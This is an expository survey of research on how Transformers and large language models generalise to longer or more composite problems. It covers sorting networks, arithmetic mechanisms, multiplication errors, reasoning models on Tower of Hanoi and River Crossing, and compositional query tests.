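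Gatmiry and colleagues gave their networks $K$ different whole numbers between 1 and $N$ in random order, and the networks wrote them out from smallest to largest. After each number, the network had to find the next larger one in the list. A single attention layer can do this, but the networks had two layers, with one attention head in each, and no position encodings.

In most experiments, the training lists had 16 numbers and the test lists had from 2 to $N$. Every training list was new, so perfect accuracy in training meant perfect accuracy on held-out data too. The networks being compared all reached perfect accuracy. They were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

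### Removing the second attention layer

To find out whether a trained network used its extra layer, Gatmiry and colleagues removed only the second attention layer. Some networks still sorted every list correctly, while the others got almost none right. Removing the first attention layer reduced accuracy to zero in every network.

Gatmiry and colleagues call a network single-stage if it doesn't need the second attention layer and two-stage if it does. Only the two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly. Held-out accuracy did not distinguish the two types, just as it did not distinguish the seed-dependent rules for English questions.

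A single-stage network seems to work as follows:

1. At the number just written, the first attention layer gives most weight to the next larger number in the list and some weight to other slightly larger ones.
2. The result is a blend of several candidates. On 16-number lists, about 3.6 of them have a weight above 0.04.
3. The feedforward layers, which process each position after attention, pick the right number from the blend.

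The third step is a hypothesis that would explain why these networks still answered correctly when attention put the most weight on a wrong number.

In a network with two attention layers, each layer's role depends on the gap between one number and the next. At a gap of 1, most of these networks found the next number even without their second attention layer. At large gaps, the first layer mostly attends to the separator or to numbers already written, and the second layer finds the answer. Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed this by forcing attention onto a wrong number. At gaps of 20 or more, forcing the second layer's attention nearly always changed the output to that number, while the first layer had almost no direct effect on the output.

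At medium gaps, the first layer seems to set an upper limit on the second layer's search. In one test, the number just written was 250, and Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a larger number $x$. The second layer then usually attended most to a number between 250 and $x$. This number rose with $x$ but levelled off at about 300. At typical gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

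### Longer lists are more crowded

Suppose a list contains the number $v$, which is below $N$. The other $K-1$ numbers are a random selection from the remaining $N-1$, so the list also contains $v+1$ with probability

$$\frac{K-1}{N-1}.$$

The average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. The table gives both quantities for $N = 512$, along with the chance that the list contains all of the next three whole numbers.

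| Numbers in the list | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 30.2 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1 |
| $v+1$ is in the list | 2.9% | 12.3% | 49.9% | 100% |
| $v+1$, $v+2$ and $v+3$ are all in the list | 0.002% | 0.18% | 12.4% | 100% |

About 38% of 16-number lists contain at least one isolated pair of consecutive numbers, so a network that always got these pairs wrong could not have reached perfect accuracy. But only about one in 3,000 contains a run of four consecutive numbers, so a network can handle these runs badly with almost no effect on its training loss. Such runs are common in lists of 256 numbers.

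Single-stage networks could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, even when the list was no longer than those in training. Close spacing between numbers can therefore cause failure without any increase in length, which favours the explanation that these networks had learned a heuristic.

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained networks on lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 256, then tested them on lists of 32 consecutive numbers. The two-stage networks made no errors, while the single-stage networks got 89% of the numbers right. Such lists have an expected frequency of about $10^{-39}$ in training, so the two-stage networks cannot have learned to sort them from examples of them. Single-stage networks also made no errors on consecutive numbers when trained on more crowded lists of 64 numbers.

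Even the two-stage networks had not learned a rule that works on every list. All the networks failed abruptly once a gap exceeded a certain size, although two-stage networks typically handled larger gaps. The limit was lower after training on longer lists, in which large gaps are rarer. Testing on longer random lists cannot reveal this weakness, because their gaps are smaller.

### What determines the procedure

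When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Making the second layer's initial weights 30% larger raised the number to 100, while making the first layer's 20% larger lowered it to zero. This may be because larger initial weights produce larger gradients, so the layer that has them learns first. If the first layer solves the task early, little error remains to train the second.

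Making the task harder also produced more two-stage networks. Nearly all networks were single-stage with 64 possible numbers, but most were two-stage with 512. Wider networks were more often single-stage, which suggests that networks learn to use the second layer when the first has too little capacity.

Networks can sort longer lists without a second stage. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads, every network they trained could sort longer lists, including those that used only one layer. The removal test therefore predicted generalisation only for networks with one head per layer. A second stage also did not guarantee perfect generalisation, since no two-stage network trained on lists of four numbers achieved it.

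### Finding the minimum reverses the result

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Some networks again needed the second attention layer and others did not. On this task, though, the networks that did not need it did better on longer lists, so the more complex solution does not always generalise better.

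The two groups failed on different inputs. Two-stage networks did worse when many numbers were close to the minimum, and single-stage networks did worse on some lists with duplicates. Duplicates are difficult because their attention weights add up. If the minimum has attention score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the second-smallest number has score $a_2$, the minimum outweighs the copies only if

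$$e^{a_1} > n e^{a_2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a_1 - a_2 > \log n.$$

Crowding and duplicates both become more common in longer lists, but crowding affects far more of those lists. In a list of 16 numbers, an average of 0.2 other numbers are within 50 of the minimum. In a list of 256, about three are, while any given number has a 6% chance of having a duplicate. This fits Gatmiry and colleagues' explanation that a network generalises well if the inputs it handles badly stay rare.

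### Narrow patterns in arithmetic

Researchers can train hundreds of small sorting networks and compare them, but with a large language model they usually have to work out what one trained network does. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It used only numbers that each model represents as a single token, which for Llama3-8B meant numbers up to 1,000.

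1. They ran the model on one problem, replaced the output of one component with its output on a different problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. This method is called activation patching.
2. A few attention heads turned out to copy information about the numbers and the operator to the final position, where feedforward layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything else with average values, these components retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer.
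3. Each feedforward layer contains thousands of neurons, which are individual numbers computed from its input. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers.
4. They plotted each of these neurons against the two numbers in the problem and compared the plots with a list of simple patterns. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180. They could match 91% of the neurons to a pattern.

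Several such patterns together can identify an answer. For 226 − 68, a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 possibilities. If another responds to results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and a third that responds to a remainder of 2 after division by 3 leaves 158. In practice, each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern rather than ruling out the others, and the model picks the answer with the highest total.

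Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons that matched one pattern. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. It fell much more when they switched off the neurons for all the patterns that fit a particular problem. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

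The experiments show that these neurons matter but do not rule out an algorithm. A neuron that is active when the difference between two numbers lies between 150 and 180 depends on both numbers, so the model must already have computed something about that difference. The pattern describes when the neuron is active but doesn't explain how the model gets that information. Nikankin and colleagues also defined the set of patterns themselves, and they acknowledge that it reflects human expectations.

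Matching neurons only partly explain the models' mistakes. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less in total.

### Addition as rotation

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposed an algorithm for how two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a third, Llama3.1-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of all 10,000 problems, respectively.

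Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number $a$ partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles. They describe the model's internal state as a fixed matrix multiplied by nine numbers, which are $a$ itself and the pairs

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

On the circle with $T = 10$, numbers with the same last digit share a position. The circles and the straight line for $a$ together form a helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles. For 27 + 48, the angles on the $T = 10$ circle are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, so the last digit is 5. On the $T = 100$ circle, the angles 97.2° and 172.8° add up to 270°, which corresponds to 75. The straight line distinguishes 75 from 175, which share a position on that circle.

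To test the helix, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced the model's internal state at that number. Inserting the actual state for the right number raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. Approximating that state with a nine-number helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary that also used nine numbers and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the circles for addition. On integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the statistical summary matched or beat the helix, so other operations may use additional structure.

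In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry the two numbers to the final position. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers build that helix using an identity such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but they could not isolate the calculation. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods in use.

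The two accounts overlap more than their conclusions suggest. A neuron that reads the ten-step circle for $a+b$ would be active whenever the sum has a certain last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues' method could classify it as a heuristic. Some of their pattern-matching neurons may therefore be reading the result of a rotation. Neither study shows whether all of these neurons work this way or whether the models combine rotation with unrelated shortcuts.

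Even if GPT-J adds by rotation, this procedure may not extend to larger numbers. Its number representations jump sharply at 100 along their main direction of variation, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. All three models also did worse on larger numbers between 0 and 99, although an exact rotation would work equally well across that range.

### A small GPT that fails on three-digit sums

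It is hard to tell which sums were in a language model's training data. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) avoids this problem by training very small Transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in `49+07=056`. These sums contain all 200 single-column cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. A table of these cases scored 100% on a random held-out split, so a high score on such a split would have shown only that a model had learned single columns.

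A one-layer network got 92% of the two-digit sums exactly right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero on each number, as in `049+007=0056`, which shifts the digits' positions without changing the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Including this layout in training raised accuracy on it to 44%. More structured position encodings improved the prediction of individual characters but left exact match near zero.

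The next problem was the hundreds digit of the answer. In all the training sums, this digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise, so a network that writes down the carry is always right on them. But in `241+320`, the hundreds digit of the answer is 5 and the carry is 0. The network scored the carry much higher than the correct digit. Adding targeted examples changed this, but adding extra copies of existing training sums did not.

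Even then, exact accuracy on genuine three-digit sums was at most 4.5%. For sums without a carry into the hundreds, the network got the first two digits of the answer right 69% of the time but rarely completed the rest. Shintani compared equally large sets of additional training examples aimed at this problem:

| Added examples | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
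|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits following the correct upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

In a larger, two-layer network, most of the remaining errors affected only the tens digit. The network tended to make that digit too small when there was no carry into the hundreds and too large when there was one. Training examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on sums that carry into the thousands from 66.4% to 82.2%, and accuracy improved in nine of ten paired runs.

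Shintani concludes that the failure has four stages: layout, the carry, joining the upper and lower digits, and the tens digit. The evidence for the first two is strong. The layout test changes only the layout, and the control shows that more training alone does not correct the hundreds digit. Writing the carry in the hundreds column is also a clear example of a heuristic, because the training sums contain no evidence against it. The network had practised every single-column case, but not in that column.

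The evidence for a fixed sequence of stages is weaker. Shintani applied the repairs in only one order, and another order might have revealed the problems differently. The controls in the table also start at 31% to 42%, far above the 2.5% to 4.5% achieved by the carry repair, and the comparisons do not show what caused the rise. Each repair added relevant examples to the training data, so the final accuracy is not evidence that the original network could add three-digit numbers and had only failed to apply the rule.

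### Recovering a missing entry in a rule

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, also from March 2026, makes a seemingly opposite claim. Its main experiment uses a row of 101 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The training loss excluded predictions for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns, so the network never directly received the correct answer for that pattern.

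Copying the answer from similar patterns gives the wrong result. If the missing pattern is 111, the correct answer is 1. The patterns 110, 101 and 011 each differ from it in one cell, and their answer is 0. The same happens for any missing pattern, because changing one cell always changes the answer.

The network could still learn the missing values indirectly. In training it predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as input to the next step, so a wrong value for the missing pattern caused errors at later positions that did count towards the loss. An equation solver confirmed that the data always determined the missing values when two steps were visible, and never did when only one was.

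After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing answer, and all 8 were on two of the eight patterns. With 220 passes, most runs on the other six patterns also succeeded. On a related rule, all ten runs succeeded when the network fed its predicted probabilities into the next step. Only one succeeded when the network first rounded them to 0 or 1, and none succeeded when it predicted a single step.

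These results show that a Transformer can do more than copy answers from similar examples, but not that it can learn a rule without evidence for it. The network received seven of the eight answers directly, and the training data determined the eighth. Recovery was unreliable with less training, even though the information was available.

Inspecting the weights adds only limited evidence. An exact formula fitted to two successful networks contained the interaction terms that the rule requires, but it had eight coefficients for eight patterns, so it could have matched any set of answers. The more informative result is that the correct answer could not be read from the network's state after the first layer but could be read every time after the second.

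A second experiment used pairs of operations on whole numbers, such as "exclusive or" followed by "or". It left one of the 49 pairs out of training and tested the Transformer on it. The Transformer's average accuracy was 41.8%, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity-based method. But a method that first reconstructed each operation from the training examples scored at least 99% on the seven pairs with reported figures. The Transformer had learned something about the separate operations but combined them much less reliably than the training data made possible.

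Neither experiment tests length generalisation. The first rule is parity, but always over three cells, so the network does not have to combine more cells when the row is longer. Success on this rule therefore does not contradict the failures on parity over whole strings.

### Looking inside a failure

Interventions can show whether a network uses a given component or internal value, which accuracy alone cannot. They can also identify inputs that will cause errors, such as crowded lists of ordinary length. But the arithmetic studies of language models used small numbers and mainly traced correct answers, so they show how a model may get a problem right but not what goes wrong on harder ones.

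Falling accuracy on multiplications with more digits could come from a collection of narrow patterns or from a general procedure with unreliable steps. Correcting one intermediate value during a failed calculation would test this more directly. Liang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the stored entity in a looped Transformer. If correcting a single carry in a long sum made all the remaining digits right, the rest of the procedure would be working at that length. If the following digits stayed wrong, something besides that carry would also be failing.

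## Large language models on larger multiplications and puzzles

Shintani could list every sum in the small networks' training data. This is impossible for most large language models, because developers rarely publish their enormous training sets. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) point out in *CompoST* that even when the data are public, as for the OLMo models, researchers can do little more than search them for exact matches. Researchers can therefore only infer that a question is out-of-distribution for a large language model.

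Most researchers use larger problems as a substitute for a harder test split. There are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers, and a training set could contain many of them. There are about $8 \times 10^{29}$ ways to pair two 15-digit numbers, so almost any such multiplication is new to any model. But the examples in an ordinary held-out set are also new, so novelty alone doesn't make a split harder. Large multiplications resemble a harder split only if *all* problems of that size are rare in the training text, which is plausible but hard to check.

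Larger problems also take more work. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits strongly predicted accuracy. By this measure, 345 × 678 scores 36 and 300 × 400 scores 12. When accuracy falls on larger problems, the cause may be unfamiliarity, the extra work, or both.

### Multiplication as a graph of steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured the work each problem requires by drawing it as a computation graph. Every value the standard written method produces is a node, and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry makes 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The depth of the graph is the longest chain of arrows, and its average parallelism is the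 number of nodes divided by the depth. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider.

In early 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 55% of problems multiplying two three-digit numbers, and GPT-4 answered 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew towards five digits. It fell similarly on logic puzzles as the number of houses increased, and on a task of choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum as the lists got longer.

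Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications of up to 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits. It was almost perfect on held-out problems of those sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000, did not produce the kind of late improvement that Murty and colleagues had found with English questions.

Some digits of a product are easy to get without the full calculation. The last digit of 983 × 43 must be 9 because 3 × 3 = 9. The first digits of the two numbers also largely determine the first digit of the answer. Dziri and colleagues predicted from the statistics of the task that models would pick up these shortcuts, and found that they did.

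They also looked for evidence that models match familiar fragments. For each value in a model's written working, they took the part of the graph leading up to it and counted how often that partial calculation occurred in the training data. Partial calculations from problems the model got right were much more common in training than those from problems it got wrong. This would be expected if the model recalls fragments, but it is only a correlation, and some partial calculations may be both more common and easier.

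Newer models make more specific errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications and limited their output to ten tokens, so the models could not write out any working. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was on average within 1.1% of the correct one. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time. A random wrong digit would have the correct parity only 44.4% of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits do.

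This pattern would make sense if the model represents numbers on circles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, and the circle that encodes whether a number is odd or even is more reliable than the one that encodes its last digit. Bolton and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not examine the model's internal representations. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, so it is not a general feature of how language models multiply.

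### How small errors add up

Independent errors can make a model fail on large problems even if it has learned the rule and every step is familiar. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the model completes $n$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, this is 37%. Multiplying two 10-digit numbers by the standard method takes 100 single-digit products, plus the additions.

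The number of steps at which accuracy falls to one half is

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

This gives 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$. A model that makes errors a tenth as often can solve problems with about ten times as many steps using the same procedure.

Dziri and colleagues proved a version of this argument that allows for lucky recoveries. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a step goes wrong, and $c$ the highest chance that a step leads from a wrong value back to the right one. The probability $s_n$ of having the right value after $n$ steps then satisfies

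$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}).$$

The first term covers a correct value followed by a correct step, and the second covers a recovery. After many steps, accuracy can be no higher than $c/(c+\epsilon)$, which is about 1% when $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 0.0001$.

Dziri and colleagues assume that $c$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, because a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by chance. This is reasonable for a model that writes each step only once, but a model that checks its work could have a much larger $c$. If it corrected a wrong value with 9% probability at each step, the limit would be 90%. The proof therefore does not show that every language model must fail on long problems.

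The assumption of a constant error rate can also be checked against real results. In Bolton and colleagues' test, Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of 2 × 2-digit problems right. The last column of the table shows what its accuracy on larger problems would be if every single-digit product carried the same risk of error.

| Digits | Single-digit products | Measured accuracy | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
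| 2 × 2 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 18% | 25% |
| 2 × 4 | 8 | 11.6% | 16% |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 2.6% | 13% |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 0.8% | 6% |

Gemma's measured accuracy falls faster than predicted, especially from 2 × 4 to 3 × 3 digits, which adds only one single-digit product. The comparison is rough because larger problems also need more additions and carries. Still, Gemma apparently made more errors per step as the problems grew, which independent errors at a fixed rate cannot explain.

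Errors in addition look more like noise in a correct procedure. Wen and colleagues (2026, described by Bolton and colleagues) found that errors in ten-digit sums cluster where a carry is almost due. In 56 + 43, for example, both columns add up to 9. Nothing carries into the hundreds, but the columns contribute 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99 of a carry, so a small disturbance could push the total past 1 and make the hundreds digit wrong by one. When Bolton and colleagues fitted this noise model to Qwen's multiplication errors, it did worse than a flat line.

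### When written steps help

A Transformer that answers immediately has to fit the whole calculation into its fixed number of layers. If it writes out intermediate results, it can read them back and just has to produce the next line of the calculation, so each new token requires only a little more computation. Pruthi and colleagues' networks handled new lists of functions almost perfectly when they wrote out each result and failed when they did not.

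Training on written steps did not enable GPT-3 to solve larger multiplications. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned it on worked solutions to multiplications of up to 3 × 2 digits. It was nearly perfect on held-out problems, but failed on those with wider or deeper computation graphs. A constant error rate per single-digit product cannot explain this failure. At such a rate, a model that got 99% of 3 × 2-digit problems right would still get 98.7% of 4 × 2-digit problems right.

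One possible reason is that a longer problem may need larger steps as well as more of them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes an example in which a six-layer network with about 10.6 million weights was trained to split 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and write out each partial product. In the solutions the paper examined, the network got the single-digit products and the zeros right. But the last line required it to add as many as nine numbers at once, and it scored 0% on complete problems, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. The paper concludes that nine numbers are too many for six layers to add in one step.

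The worked solutions that Dziri and colleagues used had the same weakness. They also added all the partial products in one line, and a longer multiplier puts more numbers on that line. Written steps should extend to longer problems when each step stays the same size and the network can find the digits it needs at any distance. That ability again depends on what attention can compute at every length, as in the C-RASP analysis. Small steps are not always enough. Ebrahimi and colleagues' Transformers wrote out every running total and still failed at twice the training length.

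A model may also write steps that do not produce its answer. Dziri and colleagues tested their models on 4-digit by 2-digit multiplication, a size absent from the training data, and found at least one mistake in the working for 82.3% of the correct answers. They suspect that the models had memorised many products during pre-training.

### Puzzles of adjustable size

Later models learned through reinforcement learning to write long passages of working before they answer, and are usually called reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several of them on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

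- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forward, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
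- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning, on puzzles of increasing size. Each model tried each size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens of output. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, all of them scored close to zero. The reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and at similar or smaller sizes in puzzles with much shorter solutions, such as Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves).

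The models also wrote less near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put a correct algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes, so lack of a method was not the main obstacle.

A constant error rate per move does not fit the Tower of Hanoi results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If its accuracy there was 99%, the same error rate per move would give 92% with eight disks, which take 255 moves.

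In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins by moving the top 11 disks to the spare peg, which first requires moving the top 10 to the target peg. The first 1,023 moves are therefore the complete 10-disk solution. A model that followed the standard procedure would make its first mistake at about the same point in both puzzles. Claude apparently did something different on the larger puzzle, and neither the number of moves so far nor a shortage of output tokens explains why.

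### Replies and retests

Critics objected that the experiment had measured something other than reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. Lawsen also cited a model that cut a long solution short, writing that it did so "to avoid making this too long".

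The token limit explains failures on the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. It does not explain the collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse happens well below the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they incorrectly estimate how much they can write. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Stopping early would leave the list incomplete, but would not cause an illegal move near its beginning.

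Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether choosing tokens at random caused the collapse. When DeepSeek-R1 always picked the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had been marked wrong on unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs, but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

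In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, which the earlier models had failed to solve. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

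The 100-pair puzzle is long but has a simple solution. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the same two moves repeat until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Each actor always stays with their own agent, so these moves never break the rule. Gemini's success shows that a reasoning model can repeat a short routine about a hundred times. With four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, no such routine exists and the model has to search.

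For the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position each time. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length cannot fully explain the failures. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse and began to fail at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

Smaller models can make errors much sooner. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, without its reasoning mode, at a seven-disk puzzle. Its first illegal move was number 23. It generated another 40 moves, and its output described the puzzle as solved at move 63, which would be the right number of moves for six disks.

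Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. A model can write the program without carrying out the moves, but it needs the general method, so the result suggests that these models had that method available. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, in which case a model could recall one. They excluded tools because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

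*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave recurrent networks, including the state space model Mamba, an external memory tool that they could read from and write to, but left the steps of the computation to the networks. After training on small problems, the networks could evaluate graphs of logical operations with 1,000 nodes, but on the Tower of Hanoi they generalised much less far beyond the training sizes. For the logic task, then, the networks had learned a step that they could repeat many times once they could store the results.

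### Building larger questions from known parts

Puzzles of this kind don't separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of needing a plan. Schmidt and colleagues designed CompoST to test whether a model that can handle the parts of a question can also handle the whole. As in CFQ, the model must translate questions into SPARQL, here for DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. One question asks for the spouse of Marian Shields Robinson's child. Another asks who is both Michelle Obama's spouse and a parent of Malia Obama. Together they contain everything needed for a third question, which asks who is both the spouse of Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama.

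There are three versions with 2,803 questions each. Training includes questions with up to 75% of the connections in the full pattern in the easy version, 50% in the medium version and 25% in the hard version. The test contains the largest questions. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, compares the answers that the model's query retrieves with the correct ones.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
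| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, training questions | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, test questions | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Best model with all the parts in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The first row overstates the gap because the model had trained on the questions it measures. CompoST has no held-out questions of the same size, so memorisation may account for some of those scores. The last row is better evidence because each prompt contained solved examples that together covered every part of the new question. Forgotten vocabulary therefore cannot explain why the best model got little more than half of the available score.

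In the hard version, the fine-tuned model could handle a third condition added alongside two others, but it scored only 0.01 on questions that combined three conditions with chains of three relations. These results come from models released in 2024. The questions with more novel combinations are also larger.

### Asking a model to state the rule

Most of the tests so far use a model's answers to infer its rule. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, instead asked models to write the rule as a program. This also avoids the problem of undisclosed training data, because the test doesn't require examples that are new to the model.

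Their task turns a string of four letters into a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter has two possible values and determines four cells of the grid. The model receives all 16 strings with their grids and has to write a program that reproduces them. A program that has found the structure needs one entry per letter value, which links one letter to four cells. There are eight such entries with five items each, or 40 items in total. A program that merely lists the 16 cases needs $16 \times (4 + 16) = 320$. If $L$ is the number of items a program uses, plus 20 for every case it gets wrong, its score is

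$$C = 100 \cdot \frac{320 - L}{280},$$

with values outside the range from 0 to 100 cut off. The table gives average scores over 30 versions of the task.

| Cells that each letter controls | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 95.7 | 92.9 | 0 |
| A 2 × 2 block | 57.1 | 43.0 | 0 |
| One column | 27.3 | 30.4 | 0 |
| Four scattered cells | 0.7 | 10.0 | 0 |

The logic is the same in every row of the table. Comparing two strings that differ in only one letter always shows which cells that letter controls. But models read a grid line by line, so a row of the grid is continuous text and a column is not. The reasoning models found the rule when its effects were adjacent in the text and mostly missed it otherwise.

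GPT-4o and o3-mini failed in different ways. GPT-4o wrote short programs that got nearly all 16 cases wrong. For scattered cells, o3-mini's programs were almost always right, but they essentially listed the cases. Listing is a legitimate answer when there are only 16 cases, so a low score may reflect a preference for the safe option as well as an inability to find the rule. Programming skill was not the obstacle, at least for the four models that Xu and colleagues checked. Given the rule for scattered cells in words, these models wrote a correct program at least 98% of the time.

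Stating the rule and applying it turned out to be different abilities. Xu and colleagues showed models eight of the 16 cases and asked for grids they had not been shown. With 2 × 2 blocks, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode got 86.7% of them right, but the programs it wrote to state the rule scored only 1.9. Across models, accuracy on new cases did not correlate significantly with scores for the stated rule. A model that cannot state a rule may therefore still apply it to new cases, so failing to state it is weak evidence that the model relies on a heuristic.

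### Where the models of 2026 stand

Newer models can multiply much larger numbers than GPT-4 could in 2023, but their accuracy still falls as the numbers get longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy on multiplications of up to eight digits, while the accuracy of smaller models collapsed at four. All the models failed at 15 digits, although they could add large numbers.

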